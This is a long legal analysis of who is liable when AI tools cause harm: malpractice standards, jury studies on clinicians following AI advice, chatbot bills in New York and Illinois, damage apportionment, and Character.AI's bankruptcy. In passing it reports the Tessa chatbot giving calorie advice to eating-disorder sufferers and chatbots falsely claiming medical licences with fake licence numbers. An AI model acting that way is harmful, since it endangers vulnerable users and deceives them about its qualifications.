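England has no charitable immunity, so injured people can sue charities in the same way as companies. In *Mersey Docks Trustees v Gibbs* (1866), the House of Lords held that a public body was liable for negligence even though it made no profit.

Who pays depends on the charity's legal form. A charitable company or charitable incorporated organisation is a legal person, so the visitor would sue the charity itself. Its trustees, the people who govern it, are not normally liable to her unless they personally took part in the wrong. A charitable trust or unincorporated association is not a legal person, so the visitor can sue its trustees in their own names. Trustees who acted properly can reimburse themselves from the charity's funds, but they may have to pay whatever the funds don't cover. The Charity Commission, the regulator, can excuse trustees who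 acted honestly and reasonably from liability for breaching their duties to the charity, but this does not defeat an injured visitor's claim.

Two statutes give charities some indirect help, but not immunity. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a court deciding what care the law required may consider whether demanding a precaution would prevent or discourage a desirable activity. The Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 requires courts to consider whether the defendant was acting for the benefit of society and had taken a predominantly responsible approach to safety. A charity could use these statutes to argue that it should not have had to commission a clinical trial of every upgrade, but they would help much less if it had ignored complaints about the advice.

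## Malpractice and the professional standard of care

Courts judge a charity by what a reasonable organization would have done, but they judge a doctor, psychologist or lawyer by the standard of that person's profession. Malpractice is negligence measured against that professional standard. The standard matters for AI tools in clinics, where a licensed person usually sees the output before the patient acts on it. It may also matter when a chatbot does something close to a counselor's job with no licensed person involved.

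### How courts find the standard

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, as in any negligence claim, but the court decides what care the defendant owed in a different way. In ordinary negligence, a business cannot escape liability just by doing what its competitors do. Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a tugboat owner could be negligent for sailing without working radios even if most of the industry did without them.

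American courts traditionally judged doctors by the customs of their own profession. *A new standard of care for medical liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) quotes one version of this rule, which looks to methods "generally recognized and accepted" by the doctor's branch of the profession. According to Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, only professionals had the privilege of setting their own legal standard. A few courts refused to defer to professional custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), two ophthalmologists had not tested a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Washington's Supreme Court held them negligent anyway because the test was cheap and harmless.

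In 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which moves the general rule partly away from reliance on custom. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom informs this standard but does not determine it. A jury may therefore find that a common practice is outdated, and it may look to evidence-based guidelines. State courts are free to ignore the change, however. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), which summarizes an article in JAMA, warns doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

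Under a pure custom rule, a radiologist who works without AI is safe from liability as long as most radiologists do the same, and a doctor who takes unusual advice from a tool risks liability. Section 5 makes both outcomes less certain. A patient could argue that competent radiologists would already use a tool with a good record, even if most hospitals have not bought it. A doctor who followed unusual advice could try to show that competent colleagues would have trusted it too. Similarly, a hospital could not defend a bad tool merely by showing that every other hospital uses it.

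Whichever test applies, the parties usually prove the standard through expert witnesses. In the United States each side hires its own, and a jury decides which to believe. German judges routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge may reject that opinion if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis. English law has therefore long had a weaker version of the American reform.

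### Following, checking or rejecting the tool's advice

Legal scholars feared that the custom-based standard would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this idea on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

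Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In their story, a doctor consults the hospital's AI system and chooses a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, whose condition worsens after the treatment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

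Among the Americans, the physician who accepted standard advice scored 5.45 and the one who rejected it scored 4.74. When the AI system recommended a nonstandard dose, the physician scored about the same for accepting it (5.16) as for rejecting it (5.03). German physicians rated a colleague who accepted nonstandard advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice, which is somewhat reassuring for doctors in countries where courts rely mainly on experts they appoint.

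These results suggest that following a tool is less risky than the scholars feared, but the differences are small. The best-rated American physician scored only 0.7 of a point above the worst-rated, who still scored above the middle of the scale. Participants also heard no expert witnesses, and in a real trial a persuasive oncologist might matter more than the software's recommendation.

An AI tool can catch an abnormality that a radiologist misses. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested whether jurors judge the radiologist more harshly in that case, in a study published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in a hypothetical suit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had caught the abnormality. For the brain bleed, about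 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with about 73% when the AI had flagged the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, about 50% sided with the patient, a difference from the 56% without AI that was small enough to be chance.

A doctor therefore gets little protection from a tool that made the same mistake, and looks worse if the tool caught it. Bernstein draws the same conclusion in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This makes sense, because it is more reasonable to overrule a tool that often raises false alarms than one that is nearly perfect. A clinic that licenses a tool without asking for its error rates gives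 up that evidence.

In March 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Nearly 300 mock jurors considered another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's result already on display. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan unaided and then again with the AI's result.

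The researchers did not test why the two-reading workflow impressed jurors, but the likely reason is that a separate first reading looks like independent judgment. For hospitals, reading every scan twice uses up time that the tool was supposed to save, and in the study's scenario the second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist still missed the bleed. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such figures can help hospitals weigh whether to buy a tool and which workflow to require. They can, but a workflow that impresses jurors does not necessarily catch more bleeds.

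### The learned intermediary

A professional's judgment can also protect the vendor. In American law, a company that makes a prescription drug or medical device usually satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is the "learned intermediary" between the company and the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risk, and the patient cannot get the drug without a prescription. A vendor of diagnostic software would argue that it likewise met its duty by telling the radiologist how often the tool misses a bleed, and that the radiologist was responsible for deciding when to rely on it.

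The learned intermediary doctrine has limits that matter for AI. It concerns warnings, so in most states it does not excuse a defective design. The warning must also be adequate, and a clinician learns very little from "results may contain errors" about which patients the tool fails. The Restatement (Third) requires the maker to warn patients directly when it has reason to know that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk. A plaintiff could argue that this applies when a nurse with two minutes per patient uses a tool that gives no reasons for its answers. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a drug company that had advertised to patients.

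Cass could not have used the learned intermediary defense for Tessa, because nobody at NEDA read the chatbot's replies and exercised judgment before visitors saw them.

Even without the doctrine, courts tend to hold the person who made the final decision responsible. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering the UK and Ireland, noted that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold software developers liable. The EU's new directive is less favorable to vendors because a manufacturer cannot reduce an award by pointing to a clinician's mistake.

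### Sampson v. HeartWise

The Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) shows how these principles can apply when a clinic licenses its software. The software was a set of fixed protocols, much simpler than a generative model, but the vendor, clinic and patient had the same relationship as they would with an AI tool.

Isaac Health, a family clinic in Albertville, Alabama, had a license to use HeartWise's heart-screening program. Clinic staff gave each patient up to 31 tests and sent the figures to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into the company's software. The software marked each result normal or abnormal and generated a report, which no doctor at HeartWise looked at.

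Joshua Sampson, who was 29, took the tests in August 2015, about eight months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner then told him, in effect, that he was healthy. On October 5 he collapsed at home and died of an arrhythmia, which the autopsy traced to a congenital condition called hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial judge ruled against her on everything, and she appealed.

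Her negligence claim against HeartWise failed again. She accused the company of misreading the tests, failing to diagnose the condition and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist. But the license left "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" to the clinic, and HeartWise had not received the ultrasound images. Although the court accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, the only mistakes within HeartWise's control were entering the data wrongly and using inaccurate protocols, and she had alleged neither.

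The plaintiff's own expert, cardiologist Joseph Salloum, testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. "I'm not criticizing HeartWise," he said. On appeal, she argued that HeartWise had designed the program negligently. The court replied that her complaint had never alleged this and that no expert had testified to it. It added that she had alleged bad medical care, which falls under Alabama's malpractice statute, and that she had conceded the statute did not cover HeartWise.

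The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because of the company's marketing. A brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis," but HeartWise insisted in court that its program was for screening and could not diagnose. In the trial court, the company had disputed only whether Joshua relied on its claims, so the justices did not consider whether those claims were false or had caused his death. His mother recalled the family looking at HeartWise's website before making appointments, but she also thought he would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone. The majority left that conflict to a jury. Justice Greg Cook dissented on this point, noting that when the clinic's form asked how Joshua had heard of it, he wrote "Sister" and did not tick the box for the internet. A similar fraud claim against the clinic failed because Joshua saw the material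 in its waiting room only after he arrived for his appointment.

The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors on procedural grounds, because those defendants had asked for judgment only on fraud and the trial judge had thrown out the negligence claims as well. Two justices would have let the error stand because Alicia Sampson had not raised it with the trial judge. The court did not find that the doctors were careless, although some of the testimony was bad for them. One of the doctors, Jeffrey Saylor, said that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Joshua died.

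The case gives vendors limited comfort. The license helped HeartWise because it showed which tasks the company had taken on, even though Joshua never signed it. But the court did not decide whether HeartWise should have built the program differently. Another plaintiff could propose an obvious alternative, a program that stops and recommends a full cardiac examination when a young patient reports that a parent died of an inherited heart defect. That claim would be much harder to dismiss if an expert supported it. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a negligence suit against a company that sold electronic health record software to hospitals. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) notes that the court treated the software as a product, and advises vendors to put indemnity provisions in their contracts.

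In 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court held that patients may bring product and warranty claims against healthcare providers, but that the medical standard of care still governs those claims, which gives clinics some protection. A patient hurt by a clinic's defective AI tool in Alabama would probably have to show that the clinic fell below that standard, while the vendor could face a claim under ordinary product liability rules.

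Salloum's criticism of the clinic also applies to NEDA, which offered a prevention program to people who were already ill.

### When no professional is involved

A person can be held to a professional standard of care without a license. Under section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, anyone who undertakes to provide services in the practice of a profession must use the skill and knowledge that its members normally have, unless they represent that they have more or less. Someone who practices as a psychologist without qualifications cannot use their lack of training as a defense.

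The closest analogy to malpractice is a chatbot that claims to be a doctor or therapist. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character that claimed to hold a medical license. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other websites also gave a journalist false Pennsylvania license numbers on request. An injured user could argue that a company offering such a character has undertaken to practice medicine and should be liable as a doctor would be.

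The company would argue that it provides software and has no therapist-client relationship with the user. HeartWise benefited from a similar distinction when both sides agreed that it was not a healthcare provider. A notice that the chatbot is not a therapist may also count as representing that it has less skill. Section 5 of the malpractice Restatement refers to "similar" providers, but it is unclear which providers are similar to a chatbot. If they are other chatbots, the standard could be very low, and if they are human counselors, a tool meant only for mild worries might routinely fail it. No American court appears to have settled the question.

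Two English cases suggest a sensible middle course. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweler pierced her ears, and the judge held the jeweler to the standard of a careful jeweler, not a surgeon. In *Shakoor v Situ* (2000), a man died after taking a herbal remedy. The judge expected a practitioner working alongside orthodox medicine to check whether its literature reported the remedy as harmful, but did not hold the herbalist to a doctor's standard. Applied to Tessa, that approach would have required somebody to find out what eating-disorder specialists think of calorie targets, which they oppose almost unanimously, but would not have required a psychologist's skill in treating anorexia.

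The NEDA visitor might do better with an ordinary negligence claim against the deployer than with a malpractice claim. The professional standard would let a psychologist testify that a competent counselor asks about a person's history before discussing food. But in malpractice cases, many states cap damages, set short deadlines and require an expert's certificate early in the case. An ordinary negligence claim avoids these restrictions, and a jury could understand the danger of diet advice on that website without expert testimony.

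### New York's S7263

In April 2025, Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025). The bill would have forbidden a chatbot's "proprietor" to let it give any substantive response, information or advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Anyone harmed could have sued for actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was willful. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not have been a defense.

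The New York bill defined a proprietor as anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" the chatbot, expressly including institutions and government bodies. It exempted third-party developers that license their chatbot technology to a proprietor. NEDA would have been a proprietor. Cass is harder to place because it both licensed Tessa to NEDA and operated it. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, reads the exemption as covering developers that merely license the underlying technology. On that reading, Cass might have been liable alongside NEDA, and only the company that trained the model would clearly have been exempt.

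The bill's list of professions covered medicine, psychology, social work and mental health counseling but not dietetics, so the visitor would also have had to show that a calorie target given to someone with an eating disorder amounts to psychological or medical treatment.

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University, criticized the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He pointed out that its stated target was impersonation, but it would have covered a chatbot that never pretended to be a professional. It did not define "substantive" or specify whether a proprietor who took precautions had still "permitted" a bad answer. He expected companies to switch off useful features, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. He also thought the exemption was backward, because the developer often controls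 the training, the safety layers and how the model answers, while the organization facing the user bears the liability.

The exemption has some merit, because the deployer chooses the audience and the subject, and the injured person knows who the deployer is. The exemption also applied only to the bill's new claim, so the visitor could still have sued a vendor for negligence or a defective product. That is fair to a developer that does not know a charity is using its general-purpose model, but it is a poor arrangement for a company that builds a mental health chatbot, sells it for that purpose and changes it without telling the charity. An AI committee of the New York State Bar Association backed liability for proprietors and did not ask for any change to the exemption. In the association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee objected instead to covering so many professions at once,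 from optometry to architecture, and suggested starting where public health and safety are most at risk.

On May 26, 2026, the New York State Senate replaced the bill's text with a much narrower version that forbade operators to *knowingly* permit a chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional. It excused operators whose users had deliberately evaded the safeguards, and it no longer mentioned government bodies. It replaced private lawsuits with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which only the attorney general could seek. The exemption for licensing developers stayed. These changes met most of Roberts's criticisms but removed the only provision that would have compensated anyone.

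Even this version failed. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on June 5, the day the legislature adjourned, as it had at the end of the 2025 session. Because 2026 closed a two-year cycle, bills that had not passed both houses died and need new numbers to be reintroduced, according to the *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) from NYSAFP, the family doctors' association.

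New York did enact a law to protect children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars companies from offering minors a dozen kinds of unsafe chatbot feature. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the ban also covers users whose age the company has not checked. The law's definition of a chatbot is not limited to products marketed as companions, so it could cover a charity's open website. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that, in suits brought by the attorney general, courts could order damages, shut a chatbot down or have its data destroyed.

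### Illinois and AI therapy

The bar committee noted that other states had often begun with mental health services, and named Illinois as an example. Illinois's HB 1806, passed in August 2025, bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients.

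| Measure | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7263, original text (not enacted) | Substantive advice that would need a license | Whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not licensing developers | The injured person, for actual damages |
| S7263, amended text (not enacted) | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a professional | Operators, but not licensing developers | The attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
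| New York S9051B (2026) | A dozen kinds of unsafe feature for minors and users of unchecked age | Companies that provide chatbots | The attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Anyone who provides, advertises or offers it | The state licensing department, up to $10,000 per violation |

The Illinois act has no exemption for companies that license their technology. A vendor that advertises an AI therapist to clinics and a charity that puts it on a website could both be in breach, which avoids Roberts's objection to letting the upstream company escape liability. However, the fines go to the state, and the act gives an injured user no claim. She would have to sue in negligence and use the violation as evidence. Illinois courts generally allow this when the statute is meant to protect people like the plaintiff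 from the kind of harm she suffered.

Nevada's 2025 law is closer to what Roberts recommended, since it targets companies that represent their AI systems as able to provide professional mental health care. Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Its law sets disclosure and privacy rules and provides a defense for companies that document their testing.

None of these laws would clearly have covered Tessa. The Illinois act excludes self-help and educational material that does not purport to be therapy, and NEDA called Tessa a prevention resource. A regulator could answer that a chatbot that tells a woman with an eating disorder how to eat goes well beyond education. To stay within that exclusion, an organization has to control both what its tool says and how it describes the tool, and after the upgrade NEDA controlled only the description.

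## Dividing the damages among the parties at fault

Several organizations can be liable for one injury. Suppose a visitor to a charity's website relapses after following its chatbot's calorie advice. She proves that the integrator released an untested upgrade, that the charity dismissed complaints, and that the model's developer helped adapt its model for the tool without checking the result. Nobody can tell which part of the relapse each of them caused, so the court needs another way to divide the damages and a rule for when one of them cannot pay.

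American juries usually divide fault by percentage. In this example, the visitor's loss is $1,000,000, and the jury puts 10% of the fault on the developer, 50% on the integrator and 40% on the charity.

### When all three can pay

Under several liability, each party pays only for its own share of the fault. The developer owes $100,000, the integrator $500,000 and the charity $400,000, and the visitor has to collect from each of them.

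Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of them. She would probably choose the developer, which is the least at fault but likely to be the richest. The developer would then have a claim for contribution, which lets a party that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. It could ask the integrator for $500,000 and the charity for $400,000. If both paid, each party would bear the same amount as under several liability, but the developer, rather than the visitor, would have had to collect from the other two.

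Many states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 50% and 51% as the most common thresholds, and cites Texas for the latter. Pennsylvania uses 60%. No party in the example reaches 51%, so in Texas each would pay only its own share. With one more percentage point of fault, the integrator would be liable for the full amount.

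A charity can cross the threshold for joint liability because of another party's fault. When the law makes one party answer for another's negligence, that party owes both shares. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The appeals court added the two shares, and the 64% total made the employer jointly liable. If a court held that visitors reasonably believed the charity itself was providing the chatbot, the charity might also have to answer for the integrator's negligence. Its share would then be 90%, and it would owe $900,000 even under several liability.

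California voters adopted a different compromise in 1986. Defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses such as hospital bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

English law and the EU's new product liability directive both start from joint and several liability. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English judge then divides the loss among the defendants as is just and equitable.

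### When the integrator cannot pay

The choice of rule matters much more when the integrator is judgment-proof, meaning it has neither the assets nor the insurance to pay an award. Under several liability, the visitor collects $100,000 from the developer and $400,000 from the charity, and bears the other $500,000 herself.

Under joint and several liability, she still collects $1,000,000, and the developer and the charity have to absorb the integrator's half. American courts and legislatures that reallocate a missing share mostly do so in proportion to fault:

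new share = party's own fault ÷ combined fault of the parties who can pay

The developer and the charity have 50% of the fault between them, so the developer's 10% becomes 20% and the charity's 40% becomes 80%. The developer bears $200,000 and the charity $800,000. A California appeals court considered the same percentages in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983) and refused to split the insolvent party's share equally. In this example, an equal split would have cost the developer $350,000 and the charity $650,000.

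Under California's current rule, the visitor's recovery would depend on the kind of loss. If she had $400,000 in hospital bills and lost earnings and $600,000 in damages for suffering, she would collect the full $400,000 but only half of the $600,000, or $700,000 in total.

Reallocation settles what the defendants owe one another, but the charity may not have $800,000 either. If the visitor collected everything from the developer and the charity could raise only $300,000, the developer would end up paying $700,000 for 10% of the fault. Opponents of joint and several liability object to this kind of result. Its defenders answer that somebody has to bear the integrator's share and the visitor did nothing wrong. They could add that the developer and the charity both chose to deal with the integrator and could have asked about its finances and insurance, while the visitor could not. This last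 argument is stronger against a hospital with a purchasing department than against a small charity that received the tool for free.

The EU directive makes companies jointly liable only if each is strictly liable. In a case like Tessa's, the integrator may be the only one that is, because the developer could probably blame the integrator's design. If the integrator were insolvent, the charity would still not be liable as a distributor, because the visitor already knows who made the tool. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people whose defendant is insolvent, but does not require them to. Without such a scheme, the visitor would have to sue the charity for negligence under national law.

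### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Even a large vendor can run out of money. Investors valued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

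The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists "potential litigation related liabilities" alongside high costs. It also relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration, which show that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and that its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. With those finances, the company would have struggled to pay a large award even if it had faced only one suit.

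Character.ai had agreed earlier in the year to settle five families' cases, including Megan Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. The terms are undisclosed, so it is unclear whether those families received all their money before the company filed for bankruptcy.

Families with unresolved claims are in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing halts most suits against the company itself. Unless liability insurance covers their claims, these families normally share what remains with other creditors after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy case have been paid. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the company would treat the lawsuits, and no later account appears to have settled this.

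The auction results suggest that little will remain. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a license and certain other assets. The cash part of the platform bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, which is less than the reported debt even before legal and banking fees. The court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8, 2026.

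The families could not simply sue the new owner either. According to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances." If the judge agrees, the buyer takes over the app and its users, but generally not the seller's debts. However, in the General Motors bankruptcy, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a similar order did not bind car owners who had never received proper notice of the sale. A person whom a chatbot harmed before the sale, but who had not yet connected the harm to the chatbot, might make the same argument.

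A solvent co-defendant then matters a lot, and the rules on dividing damages determine how much it owes. Florida, where Garcia sued, abolished joint and several liability for most negligence cases in 2006. If her case had gone to trial after the bankruptcy and a jury had assigned Google 10% of the fault, Google would probably have owed only 10% of the damages. Under joint and several liability, it could have owed all of them.

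There may also be nobody further up the chain worth suing. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI cut costs by adapting open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to use, instead of building its own. The component rule would usually protect those developers if their models were sound.

### When the charity is immune

An immune charity creates a similar gap. Suppose a state's charitable immunity rule means the charity pays nothing. If the integrator is solvent and the jury may still assign the charity 40% of the fault, the visitor collects $600,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability she collects everything, but the other two defendants can recover nothing from the charity. Nguyen and colleagues cite an Illinois statute that reallocates the shares of insolvent and immune parties in proportion to fault.

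| Who cannot pay | Several liability | Joint and several liability, with proportional reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Visitor collects $1,000,000: developer $100,000, integrator $500,000, charity $400,000 | The same |
| Integrator (insolvent) | Visitor collects $500,000: developer $100,000, charity $400,000 | Visitor collects $1,000,000: developer $200,000, charity $800,000 |
| Charity (immune) | Visitor collects $600,000: developer $100,000, integrator $500,000 | Visitor collects $1,000,000: developer $166,667, integrator $833,333 |
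| Integrator and charity | Visitor collects $100,000 from the developer | Visitor collects $1,000,000 from the developer |

Both rules are harshest in the last row, where a badly injured person recovers only a tenth of her loss under several liability, and a company with a tenth of the fault pays for all of it under joint and several liability.

Utah has an unusual compromise. The court spreads the immune parties' share of the fault over everyone else in proportion, but only if that share totals less than 40%. The charity in the example has exactly 40%, so the visitor would lose $400,000 that she would have recovered if the jury had given the charity 39%.

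### When the visitor shares the fault

The example has assumed so far that the visitor was not at fault. Defendants will often argue that she was, perhaps because she ignored a notice telling her to see a doctor. Suppose the jury agrees, assigns her 20% of the fault and divides the other 80% in the same proportions as before. The developer then has 8%, the integrator 40% and the charity 32%.

Under comparative negligence, the court deducts her share and she can recover $800,000. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland's highest court declined to abandon in 2013, any fault on her part bars the claim. Most states deduct the claimant's share but bar the claim if that share reaches a cutoff, usually 50% or 51%. Tennessee's cutoff is 50%, so a claimant with 49% of the fault for a $1,000,000 loss could recover $510,000, and one with 50% would recover nothing.

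The visitor's fault also affects what she can collect if the integrator is insolvent. Under several liability she would collect $400,000 from the developer and the charity. Under full joint and several liability she could still collect $800,000. Some courts instead make the claimant absorb part of the missing share. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California court approved dividing an insolvent defendant's share between the plaintiff, a driver with 20% of the fault, and a defendant with 10%, so the driver bore two thirds of it. Under that method the visitor would collect about $667,000, with the charity paying about $533,000 and the developer $133,000. This seems the fairest of the three results, because everyone at fault shares the risk that the integrator cannot pay.

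### How mock jurors divide the blame

All of this depends on the percentages a jury chooses. Jurors may want to blame the chatbot, but they cannot assign it a share of the fault because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 American adults online and gave each one two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. Each story had a victim, a person who prompted the AI system (the "user") and the company that built the system and offered it to the public (the "deployer"). None of the stories included a separate integrator or a charity.

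Participants in the experiment divided the fault three times, first among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and divided the fault among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into payments, and they divided the fault again while a calculator displayed the amounts.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers measured in two ways whether that blame then moved to the victim or the user. Three participants who gave the same first answer to a story about a leaked manuscript illustrate the difference:

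| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, the same for all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the absolute measure, the company should take on all of the AI system's blame, as participant A decided, so B and C both let blame "leak" to the victim and the user. Under the proportional measure, the AI system's share should be spread among the others in proportion to the fault they already had. B did this, so only C's answer counts as a leak. The victim lost $100,000 in the story, and under comparative negligence he could recover $90,000 on A's figures and $75,000 on C's.

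Among answers in which someone had blamed the AI system, blame leaked in 71 of 97 (73%) by the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional measure. These percentages don't measure how much of the blame leaked. By the absolute measure, blame leaked only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17.

The lower figure is the better guide to whether jurors treat victims unfairly. The higher one counts participants like B, who kept their original balance, and it assumes that the company should take all the blame. Even the 27% may be too high. Every participant received the same instruction between the first and second phases, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers just by thinking again.

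One of the stories resembles the Tessa case. A man with obesity asks a fit friend how to lose weight quickly. An AI system gives the friend a calorie-reduction plan and warns that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first. The friend passes on both and suggests adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The man, who has a kidney condition, ignores the warning, fasts, and ends up in hospital with a $100,000 bill. Participants blamed the AI system in 9.5% of answers to this story, the lowest rate of the four.

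That is weak evidence of how a jury would treat Tessa, because the researchers wrote the story so that the AI system did not cause the harm. The man's doctor testifies that the AI plan was safe, and medical tests show that the fasting did the damage. More worrying for the NEDA visitor is that, with the AI system ruled out as a cause, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the man, which would bar his claim in most states. A disclaimer may not make a defective tool much safer, but it could give a jury a reason to blame the person who ignored it.

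Learning the financial consequences rarely changed participants' minds. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without thresholds. Two of the ten concerned the weight-loss story. In one, a participant who had learned about joint and several liability raised the company's share from nothing to 10% and suggested that the company could have trained the AI system to ask about existing conditions. In the other, under a rule that bars victims with 50% or more of the fault from recovering damages, a participant cut the man's share from 60% to 45%, which would have raised his award from nothing to $55,000. This participant did not mention the rule and wrote only that the company deserved a heavier penalty.

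Nguyen and colleagues use these results to argue for joint and several liability among parties that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit defendants to their own shares of the damages, make a similar exception for pollution. They expect jurors would seldom invent fault to make a rich company pay. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the researchers did not tell participants which party in each story had money. Real jurors would know that Google is richer than a teenager's family. All the participants also had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, without hearing lawyers or witnesses.

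The proposal would protect a victim from a user who has no money, but it would not help when the blame falls on the victim. It would also expose a careless charity to the $800,000 bill in the example. The proposal leaves the split between a deployer and a separate developer mostly to contract law, on the ground that both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That is plausible for Microsoft and OpenAI, the example it gives, but much less so for a charity that accepts a free chatbot on the vendor's terms.

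### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado has legislated on that split for one kind of claim. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the General Assembly's official summary page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

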